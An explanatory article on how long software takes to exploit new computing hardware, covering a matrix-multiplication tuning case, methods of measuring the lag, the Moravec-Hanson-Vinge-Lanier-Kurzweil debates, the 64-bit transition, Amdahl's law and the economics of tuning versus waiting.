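# How quickly software makes use of new computing power, and whether more programmers shorten the delay

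## What does it mean for software to lag behind hardware?

Software lag is the time between when programmers can get a new computer and when programs use the power it added. A program written for an older chip may run on a newer one but leave most of it idle. When chip makers began to put several processors on one chip, the US National Academies warned in *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) that the design could succeed only if programmers could develop software to exploit it. The measured lag for the same machine can be weeks or a decade, depending on what one times.

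*The Scalability-Efficiency/Maintainability-Portability Trade-off in Simulation Software Engineering* (2016) gives a small example of software leaving computing power unused. The textbook program for multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 grids of numbers has four lines. On a modern computer, it ran at 0.22 billion operations per second, the peak speed of a 1996 Intel Pentium. After tuning, the same calculation reached almost half of the modern computer's maximum speed. The untuned program gave correct answers and no error message, so nothing in its output showed that it could run much faster.

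### The parts of the machine and of its software

A processor core is the part of a chip that carries out instructions, and most chips now have several. An accelerator is a chip built for one kind of calculation; the best-known examples are the graphics processors (GPUs) used for AI. A machine's peak performance is the most operations it can do per second, and a program's utilisation is the share of that peak it achieves.

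Several layers of software sit between the chip and the user. The operating system, such as Windows or Linux, starts programs and divides cores and memory among them. A compiler translates a programmer's code into the chip's own instructions before the program runs. An interpreter skips that step and carries out the program statement by statement, which is convenient but slow. A library is a collection of ready-made routines that programs can call. A kernel is a short program that carries out one operation, such as matrix multiplication, on an accelerator. (The innermost part of an operating system is also called a kernel, but the two are unrelated.) Any of these layers may need changes before an ordinary program can benefit from a new machine.

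### One starting date, three lags

A maker announces a machine, ships it to the first customers some months later, and perhaps much later sells it at a price most people can afford. Hardware availability means the date from which the programmers being studied can buy or rent the machine. That date can differ by years between a national laboratory and a student, even for the same chip. Counting from the announcement overstates the lag, because hardly anyone outside the company could test a program on the machine yet.

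The finishing line can stand in three places. Time to working software ends when programs run correctly on the new machine. Time to efficient software ends when they reach a stated share of its peak performance, and a figure without the share means little. Time to new uses ends when someone invents a program that was not practical on earlier machines. Here is an invented accelerator with invented dates:

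| Date | Event | Time since availability |
|---|---|---|
| January 2030 | The maker announces the chip | 1 year before |
| September 2030 | Two large laboratories receive the first machines | 4 months before |
| 1 January 2031 | Anyone can rent one by the hour | 0 |
| 22 January 2031 | Existing programs run correctly | 3 weeks |
| January 2033 | The usual library reaches 50% of peak | 2 years |
| January 2041 | Someone releases a program of a kind that earlier machines could not practically run | 10 years |

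Three weeks, two years and ten years are all correct answers to "how long did software take?" If the threshold had been 20% of peak, the library might have passed it within months. The ten-year figure is the least certain, because the new program may also have needed an idea or data that did not exist in 2031. In that case, the chip was ready, but software was only part of what was missing.

### One calculation on one computer

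The best-known demonstration of how much of a computer's speed a program can leave unused is in *There's plenty of room at the Top*, a 2020 *Science* article by Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues. They multiplied two matrices in plain Python, an interpreted language, and then in successively better-tuned versions. According to Mytton's *Paper notes*, the article reports that rewriting the program in C, a compiled language, made it 47 times faster, and that the last version was 62,806 times faster than the Python one. A slide by the computer scientist John Hennessy (2020) splits the gain into factors of about 50, 7, 20 and 9, which multiply to 63,000.

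MIT teaches the same case with slightly different timings, which give a total of 53,292. The times below come from that version because *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication* (Chen, 2025) sets out every step, and they can't be combined with the article's times. The computer was a rented Amazon server with 18 Intel cores. Each core ticks 2.9 billion times a second and can do 16 arithmetic operations per tick, so the server's peak speed is about 2.9 billion × 18 × 16, or 835 billion operations per second.

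Each matrix has *n* = 4,096 rows and as many columns. To get one entry of the result, the program takes a row of the first matrix and a column of the second, multiplies them number by number and adds up the products:

*c*ᵢⱼ = Σₖ *a*ᵢₖ *b*ₖⱼ

That comes to about 2*n*³ operations, or 137 billion. The machine could do them in a sixth of a second at peak speed, but the Python program took almost six hours.

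| Version | Time (seconds) | Gain over the step before | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | – | 0.0008% |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8× | 0.007% |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1× | 0.014% |
| Loops in a better order | 178 | 6.5× | 0.09% |
| Compiler optimisation switched on | 54.6 | 3.3× | 0.3% |
| Work split across the 18 cores | 3.04 | 18× | 5.4% |
| Matrices cut into blocks | 1.30 | 2.3× | 12.6% |
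| Compiler set to use this chip's vector instructions | 0.70 | 1.9× | 23.5% |
| Vector instructions chosen by hand | 0.39 | 1.8× | 41.7% |

Python is slow because of its interpreter. Algorithmica's *Programming Languages* reports that a similar program takes about 880 processor cycles for each multiplication, because the interpreter must first look up what the names *a*, *b* and *c* refer to and what kind of object each is. Java, the next language in the table, translates the busiest parts of a program into machine code while it runs, and C translates the whole program beforehand.

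The next gain comes from changing the order of the program's loops, not its language. The program has three loops, one inside another, and a programmer can nest them in six orders without changing the answer. Running times range from 178 to 3,057 seconds, depending on the order. A processor fetches numbers from main memory in blocks of eight and keeps recent ones in small, fast stores called caches. A good order moves along the rows of the matrices and uses all eight numbers, while a bad one moves down a column and uses only one number before fetching another block. Chen found that the data the program needed was missing from the last and largest cache 7.7% of the time with the original order and 1.0% with the better order.

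Up to this point, 17 of the 18 cores had been idle. Adding one keyword in front of a loop spreads its work across all of them, but the running time depends heavily on which loop it is. Putting the keyword in front of the outermost loop cut the time to about 3 seconds. The two other placements Chen tried took 10.6 and 532 seconds, the latter almost ten times as long as on a single core.

The remaining steps make better use of the chip's caches and vector units. A single row of one matrix fills a core's smallest cache, so the program now repeatedly cuts the matrices into quarters until the pieces fit. Misses in that cache fell from 8.6 billion to 64 million. The next step makes fuller use of the vector units, which apply one instruction to several numbers at once. The compiler was already using them two numbers at a time, and two more switches let it use everything this chip offers. One of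 the switches relaxes the rules of arithmetic and can alter the last digits of the result, so someone has to judge whether that is acceptable. In the last version, the programmers chose the vector instructions themselves, rearranged the data to suit them, and tested many variants.

### Who can do which step

Many people know Java or C well enough to move a program there from Python. Switching on the compiler's optimisation takes a few typed characters and the knowledge that the switch exists. A beginner could reorder the loops by swapping two lines, but would be unlikely to think of it without knowing how a cache works. The same is largely true of placing the parallel keyword. The blocks and the vector instructions need a specialist. The changes in the last three rows of the table contribute a factor of only about 8 to the total speedup of 53,000, but they raise the program's use of the machine's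 capacity from 5% to 42%.

People who can do this are scarce. In a podcast interview with MIT CSAIL Alliances, Leiserson said that companies cannot find graduates with any understanding of performance, so they mostly hire people in their 50s and 60s, who learned the skill when it mattered more, or train their own. The shortage would ease with diffusion of skill, which is the spread of the ability to program a kind of machine from a few specialists to many people.

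A library gets round it in another way. Intel's own mathematics library did the same multiplication in 0.41 seconds, 40% of peak, and a programmer who calls it need know nothing about caches. PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018), an independent repeat on a laptop, had simple C 237 times faster than Python and a call to NumPy, a free library for Python, 2,992 times faster. (The gain from C alone is thus 18, 47 or 237, depending on the set-up, so nobody should lean on any one of these factors.)

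Few programs have this much to gain. Chen calls matrix multiplication an exception, Leiserson said in the interview that most applications will not see such a speedup, and the abstract of *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* calls the expected gains from software, algorithms and hardware design "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic". But the same kinds of waste are common in other programs. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI coding agents, covers four sources of lost speed in mature software: compiler settings, missing vector instructions, poor use of memory, and missing or clumsy parallelism. Every step in the matrix multiplication example after the move to C addresses one of these.

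Tuning also has drawbacks. The 2016 case at the start of this section came with a warning that code gets harder to maintain and to move to another machine as it approaches peak performance. The 0.39-second program is tuned for one family of Intel chips and may need retuning for a later chip, which is one of several reasons software takes time to make use of new hardware.

### Ways of measuring the lag

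The matrix example shows how much power a program can leave unused on a given machine. A lag is a length of time, so measuring it also requires dates, which the example doesn't include.

The most direct way to measure the lag is to track utilisation from the day the machine becomes available until it passes the chosen share of peak. This measures how long software takes to become efficient, but not how long new uses take to appear. It can also mislead, because it counts operations whether or not they were needed. A method that does half the arithmetic may finish sooner but score lower. In data centres, utilisation can also mean how busy the servers are. Mytton puts the best large cloud operators at around 50% in that sense, and most systems well below it. A core that runs the Python program for six hours is fully busy throughout, yet the server delivers less than a thousandth of one percent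 of its peak.

Another way to measure the lag is to run successive versions of a program on one machine, since any speed the later versions gain was available from the start. *High Performance Computing for Geospatial Applications* (2019) cites an early example, a 1984 report on mapping software whose largest problem took 747.4 minutes in Basic, an interpreted language, and 5.9 minutes in C. But a gain may come from better mathematics that would have helped on any computer, and the versions may stop getting faster only because the programmers have moved on to a newer machine. Versions can also get slower. *A graphical user interface software for lattice QCD based on Python acceleration* (2024) reports that the matrix program took seven hours in Python 2 and nine in its successor, Python 3.

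Researchers can also run today's software on old machines. A list of links compiled by Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, includes a comparison of programs for solving logic problems in which new software on old hardware beat old software on new hardware. Such tests are a way to look for hardware overhang, meaning existing computing power that better software could turn into much higher performance. They don't show whether anyone could have written the software at the time. If a new program depends on an idea from last year, an old machine could have run it decades ago, but no amount of programming skill would have produced it then.

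The last method uses release notes and records of code changes, so it requires no old machines. It measures the time between the date programmers could first get a chip with a new feature, such as a second core or a new set of vector instructions, and the date a program first used that feature. These dates are exact and easy to collect, and they work well for measuring the time to working software, but they are of little use for measuring efficiency. For example, the matrix program that took 532 seconds counts as a success by this measure because it uses all 18 cores.

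## Who argued that software follows hardware, and how closely?

The argument that software must lag behind hardware rests on three premises:

1. Nobody can test a program on a machine that nobody has.
2. The techniques that make a program fast depend on the machine.
3. When a machine is new, few people know those techniques.

If all three hold, programs that use a new machine's power will arrive some time after the machine does. If more people learn the techniques, the delay should be shorter, but only if a shortage of skilled people is causing it. The cause may instead be a missing idea, missing data or a lack of money.

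Several writers each contributed part of the argument that software follows hardware, most of them while trying to predict when a machine would match human intelligence. None of them seems to have linked the length of the delay in years to a number of programmers. They mainly debated how long it takes for new uses of computing power to appear, and some of their disagreements arise because they measure that time from different starting points.

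### Time for false starts

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, predicted that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He relied on the steady improvement of hardware, and thought it probably foolish to expect a machine as intelligent as a person before there was hardware as powerful as a brain. Even then he expected a delay. Devising the software would probably be tricky and involve many false starts, so self-aware machines would come only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. (He mentioned the opposite case, in which a weaker computer runs a human-like mind slowly, and called it farfetched.)

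Vinge put no figure on "substantially", but even a fairly ordinary delay would produce a huge surplus of computing power, because hardware keeps improving while programmers experiment. If hardware doubles in power every *d* years and the software arrives *L* years after hardware matches the brain, the computers that run it will be 2 to the power *L*/*d* times as powerful as the brain. A ten-year delay would make them about 100 times as powerful if hardware doubles every 18 months, and about 1,000 times if it doubles every year.

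A contributor to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998), a collection of replies by Robin Hanson, David Brin and others, guessed at a much shorter delay, with methods such as neural networks and genetic algorithms succeeding in "perhaps as little as a few years" given adequate hardware. The contributor called this an intuition and allowed that the software might be very hard.

Neither view was easy to check, because nobody knew when to start measuring the delay. Vinge describes a workshop in August 1992 at which most participants thought that hardware as powerful as the brain was ten to forty years away. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were already within a factor of 1,000 of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, in which case the computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion.

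### Which computers the researchers had

Part of software's apparent lag behind hardware disappears if we count only the computers AI researchers could use. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that the performance of AI programs improves at the same pace as researchers get access to faster hardware. He wrote that computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to an AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS (million instructions per second).

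AI research ran on computers of about 1 MIPS or less until 1990, which Moravec blamed mainly on money. In the 1950s the few AI centres had the largest computers of the day, such as the IBM 704, which provided a good fraction of 1 MIPS. AI budgets then shrank about as fast as computing got cheaper. Laboratories spent the 1970s on the PDP-10, at just under 1 MIPS. In the early 1980s many bought a VAX, which gave 1 MIPS for $100,000, and by the middle of the decade a researcher might have a Sun-3 workstation, which gave the same for $10,000. By 1990 a $1,000 personal computer could do as much. Researchers didn't need anything cheaper than that, so the power available to each of them began to rise, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. During those years programs began to read text, recognise speech and drive across the country. Moravec also blamed habit, since some researchers still felt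 that the early machines ought to have been powerful enough.

Computer chess is Moravec's main exception. Chess brought publicity, so a series of computer companies lent their best machines, and over forty years the programs rose from atrocious play to world-champion level. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer would need about 16,000 instructions to examine each position, so Moravec rated Deep Blue at roughly 3 million MIPS, thousands of times what other AI researchers had. He gave some credit to good ideas and stored openings, but most to speed.

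For vision, he drew up a scale from thirty years of experiments:

| Power (MIPS) | What a vision program can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Track a white line or spot on a mottled background |
| 10 | Follow complex grey patches, as cruise missiles do |
| 100 | Follow moderately unpredictable features, such as roads |
| 1,000 | Form a coarse three-dimensional picture of its surroundings |
| 10,000 | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter |

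Text recognition fitted the same pattern. Good programs for reading print began to appear at the end of the 1980s, as widely available computers reached 10 MIPS. These programs used hand-made detectors for parts of letters. Programs that learned unusual typefaces from examples came after computers passed 100 MIPS.

On this account, software followed almost as soon as researchers got the machines, but the dates are too imprecise to establish that. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) quotes an earlier text in which Moravec says personal computers reached 10 MIPS only in 1993. The two passages may refer to different classes of machine, but their dates differ by about four years, which is as long as many of the lags one would want to measure.

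The scale also records how much power was enough for the programs people wrote, which may be more than the task requires. Moravec noted that at 1 MIPS the best results came from hand-crafted programs, so skill could make up for some missing power. Longer running times could too. He inferred the bottom row of the table from programs that already found objects in clutter at 10 MIPS but took about an hour. At 10,000 MIPS the same work would take about four seconds. More hardware turned a slow demonstration into something a robot could use, which may or may not count as a new use, depending on the definition.

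In an exchange with Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Moravec put the lag before new hardware became usable at "five years or so". He was recalling repeated attempts to build cheap special-purpose supercomputers for robot vision, including the Connection Machine, an especially large one. The hardware and compilers always took that long to work well enough for anyone to use, and by then general-purpose computers offered the same power for less. At the 18-month doubling time Moravec gives for the 1980s, ordinary computers would have improved tenfold in those five years. His figure includes delays from unfinished hardware as well as software, and he did not say whether a larger team would have reduced it.

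The philosopher Nick Bostrom included the delay in access in a timetable that used two estimates of the brain's computing power. The lower one, Moravec's, starts from the retina. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, and the retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, so a computer would need 1,000 MIPS to match it. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ operations per second. For the higher estimate, Bostrom multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, and got about 10¹⁷ operations per second.

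The fastest supercomputer at the end of 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. If speed doubled every 12 to 18 months, the best machines would reach the lower estimate between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between about 2015 and 2024. Researchers in general AI might then wait up to ten more years for machines of that power, depending on their funding. That wait doesn't count as software lag, because the researchers don't yet have the hardware. Bostrom also made what he called a wild guess about the software, that by about 2012 neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough for programmers to copy them.

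In an October 2005 postscript, he noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, above the lower estimate, and that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. In March 2008 he still saw no major breakthrough, and he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%.

The missing breakthrough doesn't refute the timetable, because Blue Gene/L was one of the rarest computers in the world, and by Bostrom's reckoning AI researchers might not have had a comparable machine until 2015. But almost nothing could have refuted the timetable for a long time, because under the higher estimate, the slower doubling and the full ten years' wait, AI laboratories would not get the hardware until 2034.

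### Did software keep up at all?

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his work in virtual reality, doubted that better hardware would bring better software. In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), an essay for the website Edge, he described "a reverse Moore's Law", in which software becomes slower and more bloated as processors get faster, until it has used up the gain. (Moore's law originally described the growing number of components on a chip, but people also use it loosely for the regular doubling of computing power.) Lanier admitted that this description was not entirely fair, since speech recognition, translation and large databases had improved, but he complained that the core techniques for making software had not kept up with hardware.

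His example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop. It had taken about an hour ten years earlier, but now had to run overnight on a much faster laptop. He gave several reasons for the slowdown. Many programs need more than twice the time for twice the data. Disks had grown faster than the connections to them. Large programs also fill up with old code whose parts do not quite fit together, and programmers rarely have time to plan ahead, because faster chips put them under pressure to release new versions quickly.

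The laptop example is weaker than it looks because the new machine also had far more storage and may have been indexing many more files. If so, it may have been using its hardware quite well even though the job took all night. Lanier (2001) offered a better example in *The Central Metaphor of Everything?* The first surgical simulation took 18 years and 5,000 patients to reach a state in which anyone could test its usefulness, and faster chips do little to speed up the supply of patients.

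Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and forecaster of machine intelligence, replied to Lanier in *One Half an Argument*, also for Edge. In 1985, he wrote, $5,000 bought a speech-recognition program that recognized 1,000 words, could not handle continuous speech and needed three hours of training. By the time he replied, $50 bought one that recognized 100,000 words, handled continuous speech and needed five minutes of training. He estimated that software development productivity doubled about every six years, while the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every year.

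At those rates, hardware doubles 12 times in 12 years and becomes 4,096 times better, while software productivity doubles twice and becomes 4 times better. The ratio between the two improvements is then 1,024, and after 24 years it is about a million.

Kurzweil's estimate of six years rests only on his memory of his own teams. He recalled that three or four people could now do in a few months what had taken a dozen or more people at least a year 25 years before. If "a few months" means three, productivity rose about 14-fold, doubling every six or seven years, which fits his estimate.

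Kurzweil thus conceded much of Lanier's point about the rates. But the ratio of 1,024 compares how much software a team can write with how many calculations a dollar buys, so it doesn't mean that programs leave all but a thousandth of the hardware idle. A program written by four people can keep thousands of processors busy. Kurzweil expected "self-organizing methods" such as neural networks to supply complexity that nobody had to write by hand. Moravec had made a similar point about programs running at 100 MIPS, which have so many adjustable numbers that learning sets them better than "overburdened programmers" can.

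In his Edge essay, Lanier saw no evidence that faster hardware under Moore's law could overcome the problems of software without new intellectual achievements. He predicted that if hardware kept improving for another twenty or thirty years while software stayed mediocre, maintaining it would take up the efforts of almost everyone alive, on "a planet of helpdesks". The number of programmers would then grow because the software was bad, and the extra programmers would do little to shorten the lag.

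Besides programmers' productivity, software can be measured by its algorithms, the methods programs use to solve problems. In *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson concluded that algorithms had improved between half and twice as fast as hardware. In one of his examples, computers solved a production-planning problem 43 million times faster after 15 years. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms a factor of 43,000.

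Hanson's preferred explanation was that hardware gains also drive gains in algorithms. There may always be plenty of ideas for better algorithms, but researchers can try only those that their computers can handle. Some good methods may also have been known already but been useful only on large machines. He therefore predicted that algorithms that run on a single processor would improve more slowly from then on, because single processors were themselves improving more slowly, while algorithms that run on many processors at once would keep improving at the same pace.

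Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, also considered what would happen if software failed to keep up with hardware. He proposed "Murphy's counterpoint to Moore's Law", by which the maximum possible effectiveness of software grows with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each doubling of hardware power would then add the same amount to software's maximum effectiveness, so exponential progress in chips would produce only linear progress in what programs can do.

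Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, described the economic consequences this could have. Large projects to exploit new hardware fail, customers lose interest in faster machines, and manufacturers slow down, so Moore's law ends even though no physical limit has been reached. Vinge offered both as scenarios, and still thought superhuman intelligence the most likely outcome short of a catastrophe. The 2007 scenario adds to the three premises that hardware also depends on software, because a long enough lag would leave manufacturers with little reason to build the next machine.

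### Problems that speed does not solve

Hanson mainly objected to Moravec's choice of examples. Progress in chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition had tracked the speed of computers, but many AI researchers had long avoided those fields because they believed that speed was the limit there. They preferred problems that they thought were limited by how much information about the world a program contained, and they blamed slow progress on how much people still had to enter. CYC, a kind of encyclopedia for computers, is an extreme case. When Bostrom described it, a team had been entering facts and rules of thumb for over a decade. If those researchers were right about their own problems, faster computers would have made little difference on those problems, and Moravec had found his pattern only in the fields where everybody expected it.

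Moravec replied that pioneers such as Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and John McCarthy had made "a giant mistake" in thinking they could get full intelligence from the conscious surface of human thought. Most of what people know how to do is unconscious, he said, and requires trillions of operations per second as well as trillions of bytes of knowledge. Hanson pressed him on the second half of that sentence. Did Moravec accept that gathering the knowledge might not keep pace with hardware? Moravec answered only indirectly. If a few researchers received 100 trillion operations per second overnight, he allowed, other bottlenecks would appear, but under the conditions of 1998 he thought computing power set the pace. (Hanson had also asked whether the typical researcher's computer mattered or the best one, which led Moravec to sketch a model that trades researchers for computing power.)

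Włodzisław Duch, a researcher in computational intelligence, made a similar objection in the same set of commentaries, arguing that AI needed the right structure as well as speed. The Fifth Generation project, a Japanese programme to build AI computers, had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform, but not much had come of it. In his view, chess required fairly simple structure, the board game Go required more, and everyday thinking required more still. This weakens chess as a comparison for the rest of AI, because chess programmers already knew roughly how to use extra speed.

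Moravec replied to Duch that a human brain is only about 1,000 times the size of a mouse's, and asked whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. AI researchers had been working with computers a hundred million times less powerful than the human brain. He also pointed to the mobile robots around him, which could not reliably cross a room in the 1980s and now drove across the country. This is a good reason to think that 1 MIPS was too little, but it doesn't refute Duch's point, because a shortage of computing power can hold research back for thirty years while other things are lacking too.

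### AI progress up to 2026

Recent AI gives both sides some support. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from a research organisation that tracks AI trends, measures software progress by how quickly the computing needed to train a system to a given level of ability falls. Its author's best guess is that it falls tenfold each year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. Published estimates run from 1.1 to 300 times a year, and the author calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Even the bottom of the author's range is a doubling every year, the pace that Kurzweil gave for hardware. That is hard to reconcile with Lanier's pessimism, at least for AI, though it doesn't address his complaints about operating systems and old code.

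Part of this software progress appears to depend on larger machines. Epoch AI discusses an experiment that compared an older kind of neural network, the LSTM, with the transformer, the design behind most current language models. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM when researchers used 10¹⁵ calculations for training, and 26 times as efficient when they used 3 × 10¹⁶. Nobody could have measured the transformer's full advantage before large computers existed. This is the best support in recent AI for Moravec's claim, and for Hanson's later idea that hardware determines which algorithms researchers find. However, it comes mostly from a single paper, which extrapolates to 10²³ calculations from experiments that used at most 10¹⁸.

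Hanson's and Duch's objection has held up too. Epoch AI's author thinks that better training data may account for most of the progress, and notes that AI companies now spend billions of dollars on data. He also credits data for most of the improvement in abilities over the year before the essay, when the computing used for training grew little. Knowledge was a real limit, as Hanson's researchers had believed. But while CYC's staff had typed in facts one by one, the systems that got past this limit learned from enormous collections of text and other examples. Learning on that scale takes the kind of computing power that Moravec said was missing.

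Vinge's claim that the hardware would have to be much more powerful than the brain is harder to judge, because it depends on how powerful the brain is. Bostrom's two estimates of the brain's power differ by a factor of 1,000, which is ten to fifteen years of hardware progress at the rates he assumed. Vinge noted in his 2005 talk that people had been working on neural networks for a long time and that the hardware might by then be good enough for them, which would mean that the idea came before the hardware it needed.

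## Why does software take time to use a new machine?

Some of the delay comes from the order in which programmers have to do the work. They need a compiler before they can build libraries, and they need those libraries before they can test the applications that use them. There are also economic reasons for delay. Software companies earn their money from machines that customers already own, and programmers can often make a program faster without changing it by waiting for the next chip.

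### The chain from chip to user

The move from 32-bit to 64-bit processors illustrates the chain because the hardware was easier to change than the software, which took a long series of steps. A 32-bit processor can directly address only about 4 billion bytes (4 GB) of memory, and by the mid-1990s many customers could afford that much or more. *The Long Road to 64 Bits* (Mashey, 2006), an article in the magazine ACM Queue, reports that the wider data path of the first commercial 64-bit microprocessor added at most 5% to the chip's area.

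The first step is for a chip's designers to settle its instruction set, the list of operations the chip can carry out. Compiler writers have to wait for this. The designers have to consider old programs, because programmers use anything a chip allows. Motorola's 68000, for example, ignored the top 8 bits of each 32-bit address, so some programmers stored other data there. Some of their programs broke when a later chip, the 68020, read all 32 bits.

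Compiler writers also need to agree on what the terms of a programming language mean on the new chip. The language C has several types of whole number, such as *int* and *long*, and existing programs relied on unstated assumptions about how many bits each type had. In 1992 engineers from rival companies met informally to choose common sizes for 64-bit machines. They had three proposals, each of which broke different programs. Several members had analysed large amounts of code, but they disagreed because they had looked at different code, and the group stayed split. The makers of Unix systems later chose one proposal and Microsoft chose another.

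An operating system is a program, so its programmers have to wait for the compiler. They also have to keep old applications running. In the move to 64-bit machines, this meant writing both 32-bit and 64-bit interfaces, and library programmers had to supply two versions of every library. Silicon Graphics, a maker of workstations and servers, at first sold its 64-bit machines with a 32-bit operating system. A fast library takes even longer because someone has to tune it to the new chip's caches. Mashey estimates that companies typically took two to three years after their first 64-bit machines to have a full set of libraries, and several more years to stop selling 32-bit machines.

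Application programmers can then convert their programs quickly. Once Silicon Graphics had a 64-bit operating system, a few customers bought more than 4 GB of memory and had programs using it within a day. Some only changed one number in a Fortran program and recompiled it. Many other applications never needed the extra memory, so their owners had no reason to convert them.

Finally, people have to change the way they work. In a 1996 interview with Stanford News, the economist Timothy Bresnahan compared computers with small electric motors. A steam-powered factory had one big power source running through the middle of the building. Small motors could go anywhere, so owners could rearrange the whole building around the flow of work, but somebody had to think of doing so first. Bresnahan expected the change to take even longer with computers, because offices differ from one another more than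 factories do.

### Amdahl's law

A program can run on a new machine and still leave most of it idle. According to *How Amdahl's low restricts supercomputer applications and building ever bigger supercomputers* (2017), since about 2005 chip makers have had no reasonable way to add transistors to a single processor, although the number on each chip has kept growing. Many of the added transistors have gone into extra cores, which speed up only the work that a program can divide among them.

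Amdahl's law gives the limit. Suppose that a program spends a share *p* of its single-core running time on work that it can spread evenly over *N* cores, and the rest on work that it can't. Then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*)

Suppose a program runs for 100 minutes on one core, and 90 of those minutes are work that can be split among cores. On 16 cores, that work takes 5.6 minutes, but the other 10 minutes of work take as long as before. The program now finishes in 15.6 minutes, which is 6.4 times as fast. Even with unlimited cores it would need at least 10 minutes, so adding cores can never make it more than 10 times as fast.

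| Cores | Speed-up, 90% parallel | Share of the cores' capacity used | Speed-up, 99% parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.1× | 77% | 3.9× |
| 16 | 6.4× | 40% | 13.9× |
| 64 | 8.8× | 14% | 39× |
| 1,024 | 9.9× | 1% | 91× |
| No limit | 10× | – | 100× |

According to UMSL's *Moore's Law*, a university course page, someone who needs a calculation done ten times faster can either wait six to eight years for a processor that fast or divide the work among ten computers today. By Amdahl's law, ten computers make the calculation ten times faster only if all of the work can run in parallel. If only 90% of it can, the calculation runs 5.3 times faster.

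The law is named after Gene Amdahl of IBM. *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* (Amdahl, 1967) defended the single processor against people he called "prophets", who had claimed for over a decade that only many connected computers could bring real progress. He thought that the housekeeping in a program was mostly sequential and would by itself limit the gain from parallel processing. Physical simulations posed further problems. Many sweep through a grid of points along one axis and then another, and on some parallel designs each change of direction meant rearranging every point in storage.

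The formula applies to a problem of fixed size, but people who get a larger machine often give it a larger problem. Suppose the sequential part still takes 10 minutes, and the 16 cores spend the other 90 minutes on 16 times as much parallel work. One core would need 1,450 minutes to do what the 16 cores do in 100, so the program runs 14.5 times as fast. This helps a weather forecaster who wants a finer grid, but not someone who wants the same answer sooner.

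Better coding often can't increase the parallel share, because each step of the method needs the result of the step before. The programmer then needs a different algorithm. For example, adding up 1,024 numbers with a running total takes 1,023 additions, one after another. A program can instead add the numbers in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on. This still takes 1,023 additions, but in only 10 rounds, and the cores can share the work within each round. Most cases are harder. A parallel method may need more arithmetic in total than the old one, or nobody may have found one yet. *The Efficiency of Parallel Processing*, a Los Alamos article written when machines with two to four processors were about to appear, warned of stringent demands on algorithms, software and hardware design.

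### Writing for the machines customers already own

Software sellers consider the installed base, meaning the machines already in use, which at first includes very few of the new ones. According to Mashey, sellers weighed the small market for 64-bit programs against the cost of supporting two versions. Digital Equipment Corporation, which had a new 64-bit chip to sell, solved the problem by paying other companies to convert their programs.

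Whether a new version of a program pays for itself depends partly on the size of the seller's market. Suppose the version costs $1 million to write and brings in $50 from each customer who has the new machine. A seller with 100,000 customers breaks even once a fifth of them have the machine, but a seller with 10,000 loses money even if all of them do. Customers also have little reason to buy a machine that their programs can't use, so the number of machines in use grows more slowly.

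### Tuning or waiting

If chips double in speed every *d* months, spending *m* months tuning a program is worthwhile only if it makes the program more than 2 to the power *m*/*d* times as fast. Otherwise, the programmer could wait *m* months and run the old program at least as fast on a new chip.

| Time spent tuning | Gain needed if speed doubles every 18 months | Gain needed if speed doubles every 36 months |
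|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.12× | 1.06× |
| 12 months | 1.59× | 1.26× |
| 24 months | 2.52× | 1.59× |

In the matrix multiplication example, choosing the vector instructions by hand made the program 1.8 times as fast. That work is worth doing only if it takes less than about 15 months at the faster rate of progress, or about 30 months at the slower rate. *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* (2022) cautiously predicts that computing power will keep growing for another 20 years, but at a gradually falling rate. If so, tuning will become more worthwhile.

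Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999), in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, did a related calculation. They were astronomers at the University of Arizona, and by their own account the half-joking paper took two days to write. They asked when someone with a fixed budget should buy a computer for a very long calculation. If the job would take *N* months on today's machine and the buyer waits *s* months, the job finishes after

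*s* + *N* × 2^(−*s*/18) months

Waiting another month to start a job finishes it sooner only if the wait cuts the running time by more than a month. If speed doubles every 18 months, this is true only of jobs that would take more than about 26 months (18/ln 2) on today's machine. For a longer job, the best plan is to wait until a new machine could do it in 26 months. For example, a job that would take 41.2 months today is best started in a year. It would then run for 26 months and finish 3.25 months earlier than if it had started immediately. If speed doubled every 36 months, waiting would help only with jobs longer than 52 months.

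*Computational Asteroseismology* mentions this result when discussing a parallel computer that researchers had built to study the vibrations of stars. Within about three years, processors had become four times as fast, and a cheaper machine with only 16 of them could have matched theirs. But by then the researchers had used their machine for a method that would not have been feasible without it. The calculation includes only the finishing date of one job, so it leaves out the value of having a working machine in the meantime.

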